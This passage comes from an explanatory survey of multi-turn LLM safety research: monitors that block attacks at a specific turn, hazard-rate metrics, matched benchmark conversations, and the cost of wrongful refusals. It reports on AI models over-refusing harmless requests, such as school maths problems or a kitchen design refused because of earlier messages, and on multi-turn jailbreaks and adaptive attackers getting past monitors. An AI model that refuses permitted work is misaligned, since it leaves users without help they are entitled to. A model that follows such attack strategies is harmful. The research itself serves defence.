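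| One label per conversation | 60.9 | 28.2 | 62.9 | 8.9 |
| Turn labels, weighted SFT | 84.0 | 34.3 | 27.8 | 37.9 |
| TurnGate | 83.4 | 41.4 | 40.9 | 17.7 |

TurnGate blocked 82% of the attacks, about half of them at exactly the right turn. That's good for such a small model, although the timing is less precise than intended. Reinforcement learning cut the share of missed attacks by 20 percentage points compared with weighted SFT, and about two thirds of that improvement came from blocking attacks before the harm-enabling turn.

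The monitor trained on one label per conversation stopped even more attacks, missing only 8.9%, and it usually stopped them early. So earlier blocking went with fewer missed attacks here, probably because no monitor can reliably identify the right turn, and one that errs early gets more chances to catch an attack. But this monitor also blocked 39% of benign conversations, compared with 17% for TurnGate, so it may have missed fewer attacks because it blocked anything suspicious more readily.

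The GPT-5.2 results are not good evidence that showing a monitor the assistant's pending reply helps, although doing so makes sense because the harm-enabling turn depends on the assistant's replies. When GPT-5.2 read the full conversation and the pending reply, it missed nearly twice as many attacks as when it read only the user's messages, but it also blocked fewer benign conversations. The two monitors used different instructions, which may explain the gap. At the least, seeing the reply doesn't help much unless the monitor can use it effectively.

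#### Is there any benefit in blocking before the harm-enabling turn?

Under Shen and colleagues' definition, blocking an attack at turn two prevents no more harm than blocking it at the harm-enabling turn, because either block keeps the user from getting enough information to do harm. The only advantage of blocking earlier is that it protects against missing the harm-enabling turn.

That follows from the definition, not from an experiment, and it assumes the conversation is the user's only source of help. In the earlier example of the five pieces of knowledge, a user who finds the last piece elsewhere has all five, even though the conversation never reached its harm-enabling turn. Waiting makes sense only if the last piece is usually hard to find elsewhere.

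Persistent users can also get around a single well-timed block. When an adaptive attacker could go back and try another route, it succeeded against TurnGate 26% of the time after one round of probing and nearly 68% after five. The other monitors tested did worse, with attacks succeeding nearly 77% of the time against the best of them. A user who is refused at the harm-enabling turn still has the earlier answers and can use later attempts to get the missing part.

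Locating the turn also seems to require knowledge of the subject. A version of the monitor trained on chemistry missed 50% of the cybersecurity attacks, while one trained on cybersecurity missed 21%. On the chemistry attacks, the cybersecurity version missed 41% and the chemistry version missed 12%. This makes sense, because it is hard to judge whether information is sufficient for a goal without some knowledge of what the goal requires.

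#### From a monitor to a training target

TurnGate shows that a monitor can sometimes locate the harm-enabling turn, but it doesn't show that an assistant trained to refuse at that turn would do better than one trained to refuse at another.

The monitor judges a reply that already exists, while the assistant has to decide what to write before there is a reply to judge. The harm-enabling turn also depends on the assistant's earlier replies. Suppose that turn is turn four in the stored conversation because the original assistant answered freely at turn three. If training makes the new assistant more careful at turn three, its own harm-enabling turn may come at turn five or never. A dataset with refusals at turn four would then teach it to refuse too soon. One solution would be to generate new conversations with the partly trained assistant and label those, which would be expensive but would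 keep the labels tied to what that assistant actually says.

### Measuring what the final score leaves out

A final attack success rate (ASR) gives one number for each attack. To find out whether earlier intervention helps, researchers also need to know when an attack was likely to succeed, which answers contributed to its success, and when the model first failed.

#### Turns remaining before a failure

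*Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* labels each turn with the number of turns left before the conversation first shows a safety risk. If the first risk in the phone conversation comes at turn four, the labels for the first three turns are 3, 2 and 1. RECAST, a forecaster trained on these labels, estimates the probability that the risk will appear in one turn, in two turns and so on, or not within the forecast period.

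The researchers trained the predictor on 10,000 conversations, half of them benign, and matched the conversations' lengths so that it couldn't rely on length. It predicted 88.3% of the failures, an average of 2.41 turns in advance, and raised false alarms 12.3% of the time. Attack success rate (ASR) can't measure this warning time, which matters because a developer might use the time to have the model ask a question or narrow its answer instead of refusing abruptly.

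In the phone conversation, though, a warning 2.41 turns in advance would come while the stalker's and the frightened user's messages are still identical. At that point, the forecast could only reflect how often such openings lead to harm, and an estimate learned from data in which half of all conversations are harmful would be much too high for ordinary users. The result shows that many simulated attacks can be recognised early, but it doesn't show that acting on an early warning prevents more harm than waiting.

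#### Which answers supplied the harm

The same paper also labels the earlier turns that the final harmful answer draws on, using the rule from the previous section. These labels complement the deletion test in *Not All Turns Matter*, because a turn can meet one criterion but not the other. A friendly exchange may be critical because it makes the model more compliant, even though it supplies no information. An explanation of how location sharing works may supply information for the final answer, but it isn't critical if the model would have given the same answer without it. A more reliable refusal at turn four would counter the effect of the friendly exchange, but it would not withhold the explanation.

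These labels are hard to use for scoring a defence, because a defence that works leaves no final harmful answer to trace back from. A researcher could instead take the harmful answer from an undefended run of the same attack and count how much of its content the defended model had already provided before it refused. That would directly measure what an early intervention kept from the user, which no result in this section does.

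#### The hazard rate

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-Steer*, borrow a method from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for something to happen. They work with models that read both images and text, but the method would suit any conversation. A conversation fails at the first turn on which the reply's safety score, on a scale from −3 to 3, falls below 2. The *hazard rate* is the chance of a first failure at a given turn among conversations that haven't failed yet:

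$$\text{hazard}_t = \frac{d_t}{n_t}, \qquad S(t) = \prod_{i \le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of conversations still safe just before turn $t$, $d_t$ is the number that fail at turn $t$, and $S(t)$ is the estimated share of conversations that remain safe through turn $t$.

Suppose one model fails in 10 of 100 conversations at turn three and in 18 of the remaining 90 at turn four, so its hazard is 10% and then 20%. A second model never fails at turn three but fails in 28 of 100 conversations at turn four, so its hazard is 0% and then 28%. Both models keep 72% of conversations safe, and both have an ASR of 28% if every failure counts as a successful attack. Only the hazard shows that the first model needs better replies at turn three, while the second needs more reliable refusals at turn four.

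Across five test sets and two model sizes, the models that Hu and colleagues trained stayed safe for longer than the original ones. Their training used complete multi-turn conversations, with a second model that adapted its attacks to the replies. The reward for each conversation was

$$R = \lambda\,\min_t r_t + (1-\lambda)\,\bar r,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for turn $t$ and $\bar r$ is the average over all turns. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a four-turn conversation with rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0 would earn 0.375, while one with 0.75 at every turn would earn 0.75. The worst turn counts heavily wherever it occurs. This makes the method a good way to discourage isolated failures, but the results don't compare early intervention with late refusal.

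The hazard rate can fall at later turns even if the model isn't becoming safer, because the conversations that are easiest to break fail first. The test conversations also range from one turn to ten, and a short one drops out of the calculation when it ends. The estimate is therefore accurate only if the conversations that end early would, if continued, have been about as risky as the others.

To test whether earlier intervention prevents more harm, one could train two models on the same conversations, one with a narrower reply at turn three and the other with the original reply. If early answers weaken later refusals, the narrower reply should lower the hazard at turn four. If the hazard stays the same but the user has received less of the harmful answer an undefended model would give, the earlier intervention has still prevented some harm, although the final attack success rate (ASR) would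 show no difference.

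## What each target teaches about context and costs legitimate users

The easiest way for a model to give fewer harmful answers is to refuse more often, so any gain from refusing earlier has to be weighed against the number of legitimate users turned away. That number depends partly on what the model learned from its training examples. A refusal in those examples can be consistent with many rules, and the model may learn a cruder one than the annotator intended.

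### Rules and shortcuts

| Target | Rule the annotator wants | Shortcut that fits the same examples |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse at the intent turn | Earlier messages can change what a request means | Refuse sensitive topics and long conversations |
| Refuse at the harmful turn | Judge what the user is asking for now | Ignore everything before the last message |
| Recover after partial compliance | Earlier help is no reason to keep helping | A harmful start is fine if an apology follows |

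Suppose a dataset trains the model to refuse at turn three of the phone conversation, when the former partner comes up. That example fits the intended rule, but it fits "refuse anything about tracking people" and "refuse from the third turn on" equally well. A model that learned either of those rules would also refuse to help the frightened user.

With the later target, the user asks outright for secret tracking in turn four, so a model can respond correctly without reading the first three messages. If most of the examples are like this, the model may learn to ignore earlier messages. After a refusal, the stalker could go back to asking how to tell whether location sharing is on, and the model would answer as if nothing had happened.

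Recovery examples could teach a model to retract good advice along with bad. They could also teach it to start harmful answers more freely, although the tests that blocked backtracking showed little sign of this.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence for the topic shortcut, at least in single messages. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each harmful request in a safety dataset while keeping everything else. For example, a request about breaking into an office filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. They then counted how often models refused these harmless rewrites after safety training.

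| Training | Before training | Refusals only | Refusals at 20% weight, ordinary answers at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals (Llama 3, safety training removed) | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Recovery examples (Llama 2) | 22.2% | 94.7% | 66.9% |

The models had learned to refuse much more than the harmful part. Recovery examples didn't avoid the problem, although the two rows can't be compared directly because they use different models. Even when a loose paraphrase dropped most of the original details, the models refused it 45% of the time in the first row's mixed condition and 32% in the second's.

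This result is much worse than that of the recovery-trained Gemma described earlier, which refused slightly fewer harmless XSTest prompts than the original model. Part of the reason may be that these rewrites are closer to the training data than XSTest prompts are. Xue and colleagues also detected refusals by looking for stock phrases, which can count helpful replies that include a caveat as refusals. Still, a model could pass a standard over-refusal test and fail badly on harmless prompts that resemble its training examples.

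A conversation's history can cause refusals too. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave nine commercial models 60 requests for a critical opinion about a type of institution. When a model first answered a neutral factual question on the same topic, it was less likely to comply with the same request afterwards. This happened with all nine models, and compliance fell by between 3.7 and 34.5 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's compliance rate fell from 24.7% to 0.7%.

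The first question wasn't suspicious, so the models weren't reacting to a harmful purpose. Perhaps a factual exchange led them to avoid opinions. The requests weren't dangerous either, so the result may not carry over to the phone conversation. But it shows that testing prompts in isolation can underestimate how often models refuse in conversation.

Longer histories have less predictable effects. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) found that models refused more as scenarios of 20 prompts each progressed, which it attributes to replies drifting further from what the scenario expected. Models also saw only the latest prompt and up to four of their own recent replies, so some may have refused because they lacked context about what the user wanted. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) found that AI agents' refusal rates shifted unpredictably as their context grew.

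### Building matched conversations

A matched pair keeps the cue behind a shortcut constant and changes the fact that should matter. Different shortcuts need different pairs:

- To test for the topic shortcut, give two conversations the same opening and the same vocabulary, but only one a harmful ending. The stalker and the frightened user are such a pair.
- To find out whether a model ignores the past, ask the same later question after a harmful opening and after a benign one.
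- To test for a reaction to length, send the same request with and without a harmless history.
- To test recovery, ask the same follow-up after a harmful partial answer and after a detailed answer that was entirely appropriate.

In the second kind of pair, one user might say they want to secretly follow a former partner, then ask how location sharing works. Another might say a former partner is following them, then ask the same question. A model that judges only the latest message has to treat both users alike, however good its judgement is.

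Matched pairs also help in training, because they make the shortcut of refusing everything on a topic fit the data badly. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 refusals, all about tracking people, and 1,000 helpful answers, of which only 10 are about tracking. A model that refused every request about tracking would be right on 1,990 of the 2,000 examples, so training would do little to teach it a subtler rule. If the developer adds 1,000 helpful answers to people who fear being tracked, the same shortcut is right on only 1,990 of 3,000.

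Xue and colleagues tried something like this, replacing about 22,000 general-purpose benign examples with 248 harmless rewrites of the harmful training requests. On their Llama model, refusals of school mathematics problems fell from 95.8% to 1%, and refusals on a hard over-refusal test fell from 99.9% to 59.2%. One attack success rate rose from 1.4% to 8%. The matched data clearly worked better, but a model that refuses nearly all school mathematics problems is a weak baseline. Xue and colleagues also describe the resulting refusal rates as lower than before safety training, but the rates they report are higher on all five benign tests.

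In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), both requests in a pair name the same event or institution, but one asks the model to explain something and the other asks it to advocate it. Adding these pairs sharply reduced wrongful refusals near the boundary, while refusals of the harmful versions stayed high. The wording of the refusal may also matter. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that models trained on the reason for a refusal, without a stock refusal statement, answered more of the harmless prompts that look harmful.

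Matching whole conversations is harder. For each attack, *SafeDream* (2026) has GPT-4o write a benign conversation on the topic of the attack's first message, with a similar number of turns. The paper argues that only the direction of the conversation then distinguishes the two. That seems too strong, because the attack's later messages can introduce sensitive words that never appear in the benign version, and a model could do well by looking for those words. TurnGate's benign dialogues are a better match in this respect because they share technical vocabulary with the harmful ones.

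### MTMCS-Bench: the same questions after a different opening

*MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses two kinds of matched pairs of conversations, each with three user messages about an image. In *escalation* pairs, the first two messages are identical, and the third is harmful in context in one version and benign in the other. In *context-switch* pairs, the first message states a harmful aim in one version and a benign aim in the other, and the next two questions are identical.

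One example shows people near the edge of a cliff. One user announces a plan to hurt someone there, then asks which parts of the rock are unstable. Another explains that they want to check whether the spot is safe for a photo shoot, then asks the same question. Only the second user deserves an answer, even though the two users' later messages are identical.

The judge, GPT-5-mini, scores the harmful versions for *safety-awareness* and the benign versions for helpfulness, both from 1 to 5. In the context-switch pairs, a model that ignores the opening should score low on safety, and one that reacts to the topic should score low on helpfulness. The table shows six of the 15 models tested.

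| Model | Escalation: safety | Escalation: helpfulness | Context switch: safety | Context switch: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 3.40 | 3.82 | 4.50 | 4.15 |
| GPT 4.1 | 2.45 | 3.55 | 2.85 | 3.65 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.90 | 3.48 | 4.50 | 3.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.32 | 3.45 | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.42 | 3.59 | 2.87 | 3.65 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 2.25 | 3.53 | 3.57 | 2.78 |

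GPT 5.2 came closest to using the opening as intended, with high scores on both halves of the context-switch pairs. Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly as safe but much less helpful, so it seems to have responded more cautiously to the later questions even when the opening was benign.

On harmful context-switch conversations, GPT 4.1 picked the correct description of the user's intent from four options 88% of the time, yet it scored only 2.85 for safety. It could evidently identify the intent when asked, but often didn't act on it when answering. The four options are a considerable hint, though, and a model answering an ordinary message doesn't get one. If GPT 4.1 can also recognise harmful intent without that hint, training it to act on what it recognises would be more useful than training it to recognise intent.

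Liu and colleagues also tried five defences on Qwen3-VL-8B. The best, a protective prompt called DPP, raised safety on the context-switch pairs from 2.87 to 4.05 and helpfulness from 3.65 to 3.84, but the model's accuracy at identifying harmful intent in those pairs fell from 76% to 54%. Liu and colleagues interpret this as the model answering more conservatively. That may explain the safety score, but it doesn't fit the rise in helpfulness very well.

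The scoring limits what the test can show. The safety score covers the whole conversation, including the openly harmful first message in the context-switch pairs, so a model gets some credit for an easy refusal. The main results also average the harmful and benign versions separately, so they don't show how often a model gets both versions of a pair right, which is the only direct measure of how well it distinguishes them. A model that handled 70% of each correctly could have got both right in anywhere from 40% to 70% of the pairs.

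The escalation pairs aren't a fair test of early versus late refusal either, because the scoring is based on the premise that a good model helps with the first two messages and redirects the user at the third. But the instructions for writing these conversations describe the second message as an "ambiguous hinge" that already moves towards the harmful aim. Someone who favours stepping in at the intent turn could reasonably choose that message, and the judge might then mark the model down for stepping in there.

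MTMCS-Bench also tests models that read both images and text, and the scores above combine conversations that include images with text-only versions of them. MTMCS-Bench reports the two separately for three models, and Claude Opus 4.5 was clearly less helpful in the context-switch pairs with images than in those without. Its low score of 2.75 probably overstates how cautious it would be in an ordinary text chat.

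### What multi-turn safety training did to harmless requests

Supporters of refusing only at the harmful turn argue that it spares users who haven't asked for anything harmful. But a model trained on data that follows this principle can still refuse harmless requests. When Lu and colleagues trained models on SafeMTData, average over-refusal across four tests rose from 9% to 37% for Llama-3-8B, from 8% to 47% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 12% to 46% for Mistral-7B.

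The late refusals in that data and the ordinary chat mixed in with it were not enough to protect harmless requests about sensitive subjects, such as what methamphetamine does to the body. Lu and colleagues call these *boundary-safe* requests and argue that the model's internal representations of them are so close to those of harmful requests that training against the harmful ones also affects the harmless ones.

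Their method, X-Boundary, tries to move the two groups apart. Write $R_\theta(x)$ for the representation of a request and its answer in the model being trained, and $R_{\text{ref}}(x)$ for the same thing in the original model. Training combines three losses, each averaged over examples:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}} = \text{ReLU}\big(\cos(R_\theta(h), R_{\text{ref}}(h))\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{separate}} = \text{ReLU}\big(\cos(R_\theta(r), R_{\text{ref}}(b))\big)$$

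$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \lVert R_\theta(s) - R_{\text{ref}}(s) \rVert_2$$

Here $h$ is a harmful request with a harmful answer, $r$ is a harmful request with a refusal, $b$ is a boundary-safe request with a helpful answer, and $s$ is any example where the model should behave as before. The cosine is 1 when two representations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. ReLU turns negative values into 0, so a cosine of 0.6 adds 0.6 to the loss and a cosine of −0.2 adds nothing.

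The first loss pushes the representations of harmful answers away from where they started. The second keeps refusals away from boundary-safe answers, because the first loss tends to move harmful answers close to the refusals. The third preserves ordinary chat, boundary-safe answers and existing refusals. The first two losses have more weight at the start of training, and the weight shifts towards the third as training goes on.

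The researchers added the components one at a time on Qwen2.5-7B. All figures are percentages, and the last four columns measure over-refusal.

| Training | ActorAttack ASR | XSTest | OKTest | OR-Bench | PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 6.0 | 19.3 | 1.7 | 5.6 |
| Erase harmful answers from single-turn data | 63.0 | 9.2 | 19.0 | 6.7 | 14.7 |
| Also erase those from multi-turn attacks | 15.5 | 20.4 | 26.0 | 34.0 | 43.7 |
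| Also retain boundary-safe answers | 15.5 | 18.0 | 28.3 | 6.3 | 25.0 |
| Also separate refusals from them | 17.5 | 10.4 | 16.7 | 5.3 | 15.0 |

The multi-turn data provided most of the protection against attacks but also caused most of the increase in refusals of harmless requests. The boundary-safe answers almost completely fixed the problem on OR-Bench, but they came from the same source as that test (with overlapping prompts filtered out). They helped little on XSTest or OKTest, whose prompts people wrote by hand. The separation loss reduced refusals on those two tests as well, but raised attack success by two points.

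Adding more boundary-safe answers doesn't replace the separation loss. As the number of these answers grew, over-refusal fell but attacks succeeded more often. With 500 of them and no separation loss, the defence hardly worked.

X-Boundary is a considerable improvement, but the paper's description of the result as a "win-win" is generous. Refusals on PHTest still doubled on both Llama-3-8B (from 13.7% to 28.7%) and Mistral.

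It is also unclear how much these models learned about conversation history from the multi-turn data. An appendix describes pairing harmful answers from multi-turn attacks with single-turn queries for the method that X-Boundary builds on. If X-Boundary used the same pairs, its model learned from the answers without seeing the conversations that produced them. The over-refusal tests also use single prompts, so they don't cover the frightened user's situation.

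### Signs of harmfulness inside the model

If a model treats the stalker and the frightened user alike, it may have failed to notice the difference, or it may have noticed and not acted on it. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, looked for internal signs of harmfulness in three open models under three multi-turn attacks: Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming. They took a model's internal activations at the end of the user's message, averaged them over harmful conversations and over benign ones, and subtracted:

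$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{a}_{\text{benign}}$$

The result is a direction in the model's activation space. A new conversation gets a high score if its activations point along that direction. The score was evaluated by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

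The two kinds of conversation became easier to tell apart in later turns, especially under Crescendo and ActorAttack, possibly in part because the attacker's later messages were more openly harmful. The earlier turns also contributed, since the score generally worked less well when the researchers kept only the current message. Putting the whole conversation into one message also tended to weaken the score, which suggests that the division into turns matters somewhat.

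A direction learned from one attack worked less well on the others, particularly when X-Teaming was involved. Similarly, SafeMTData and XGuard-Train each protected best against the attack used to generate it.

Husieva and Alvarez also computed a second direction, which separates successful attacks from failed ones, and found it only weakly aligned with the first. They suggest that multi-turn attacks succeed even as the model represents the conversation as increasingly harmful, so the attacks don't work by hiding harmfulness from the model. GPT 4.1's results on MTMCS-Bench fit this account, as does the *ShallowDefend* experiment in which forcing the word REFUSE made every reply safe.

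However, the second direction is a poor measure of refusal. Its labels record whether the last reply of the attack was harmful, so vague, confused or off-topic replies count as failed attacks, just as refusals do. Mixing these replies with refusals could partly explain the weak alignment.

Another problem is that the researchers learned the directions from harmful and benign goals matched by topic, but tested them on unmatched goals. The benign test goals include cooking a turkey and finding the entry fee for the Grand Canyon. A direction that responded to sensitive topics would do well on such a test, so we can't tell from the measurements whether the models represented the user's purpose or only the topic. Running the same analysis on the stalker and the frightened user would be much more informative.

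This matters most for early intervention. The study labels a conversation harmful because of the goal behind it, so an innocent early message gets the same label as the request it leads to. The hindsight objection therefore applies, and registering harmfulness before the last turn doesn't show that a model should refuse at that point.

The measurements are also correlational, as the paper acknowledges, and all three models are standard releases, not copies of one model trained with different targets. The study therefore can't show whether early refusals, late refusals or recovery examples most strengthen the link between the sign of harmfulness and the decision to refuse. The training comparison proposed earlier could answer that if it included these measurements on matched pairs.

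### How many users each target turns away

Even a small error rate can affect many people if nearly everyone asking is innocent. Suppose 1,000 conversations open with the same two questions about location sharing, and 10 of the users are malicious. The rates in this illustration are invented.

A model trained to refuse early refuses 8 of the 10 malicious users at turn three and another at turn four, so 1 gets a full harmful answer. It also mistakes 10% of the legitimate users for stalkers at turn three. A model trained to refuse late stops 7 of the malicious users at turn four, so 3 get a full harmful answer, and it wrongly refuses 1% of the legitimate users.

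The early model therefore refuses 99 innocent people and the late model about 10. The early model prevents two more harmful answers but wrongly refuses about 89 more people, or roughly 45 for each harmful answer prevented. Refusing early is worthwhile only if a harmful answer is at least 45 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

More generally, let $q$ be the share of malicious users, $\Delta f$ the difference between the models' wrongful refusal rates, and $\Delta m$ the difference between their rates of harmful answers to malicious users. If a harmful answer does harm $H$ and a wrongful refusal does harm $C$, the early model is better when

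$$\frac{H}{C} > \frac{1-q}{q}\cdot\frac{\Delta f}{\Delta m}.$$

Here $\Delta f$ is 0.09 and $\Delta m$ is 0.2. The table keeps those fixed and changes only the number of malicious users.

| Malicious users per 1,000 | Wrongly refused: early / late | Harmful answers: early / late | Early is better if $H/C$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 / 10 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 450 |
| 10 | 99 / 10 | 1 / 3 | 45 |
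| 100 | 90 / 9 | 10 / 30 | 4 |
| 500 | 50 / 5 | 50 / 150 | 0.45 |

In the last row, half the conversations are harmful, as in many research datasets. With that mix, early refusal is better even if a harmful answer is only half as bad as a wrongful refusal. The same model could be a poor choice for a public chatbot, where the share of malicious users is presumably far lower.

Severity can easily outweigh the base rate, though. A ratio of 450 would be a low bar for a weapon that could kill thousands of people, while 45 would be far too high for a request whose worst outcome is a rude message. Using the same refusal point for both would make little sense. The phone conversation is hard partly because both errors are serious. Helping wrongly could lead a stalker to someone, and refusing wrongly could leave a frightened person without advice on how to stay hidden.

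The comparison so far counts only full harmful answers. The late model also answers turn three for all 10 malicious users, while the early model answers it for 2. If the turn-three answer alone does 30% as much harm as a full answer, the early model's total harm equals that of 1.3 full answers and the late model's equals that of 5.1. The break-even ratio then falls from 45 to about 23.

Replacing the early refusal with a narrower answer could make a bigger difference. If a narrower answer burdens a legitimate user a fifth as much as a refusal does and works equally well against the stalker, the 99 mistaken interventions burden users as much as about 20 refusals would. Early intervention is then worthwhile at a ratio of about 5, again counting only full harmful answers. Whether the narrower answer works as well depends on what the stalker still needs to know.

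The harm done by a wrongful refusal also depends on what happens next. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) simulates legitimate users who carry on after a refusal, for instance by asking a related question that still serves their purpose. If the frightened user can explain the situation and get an answer, the refusal has added only one message to the conversation. But some systems keep refusing. *The Violation State* (2026) describes ChatGPT threads in which harmless requests, such as one for a modern kitchen design, were blocked because of earlier requests. In 13 of 30 affected threads, ChatGPT's replies attributed the refusal to the earlier messages, and in four cases they suggested starting a new conversation. Such explanations aren't very reliable, but a user who has to start again loses the conversation history that might have clarified their intent.

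Developers are also likely to underestimate the rate of wrongful refusals if they measure it on tidy artificial conversations. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) tested attack detectors on generated chats about cooking, travel and similar subjects, and found that the detectors looked better on these than on real user traffic. If the early model's 10% came from a test like that and the true rate was 20%, it would turn away 198 legitimate users instead of 99. If nothing else in the original example changed, a harmful answer would then have to be about 94 times as bad as a wrongful refusal for the early target to be worth it.
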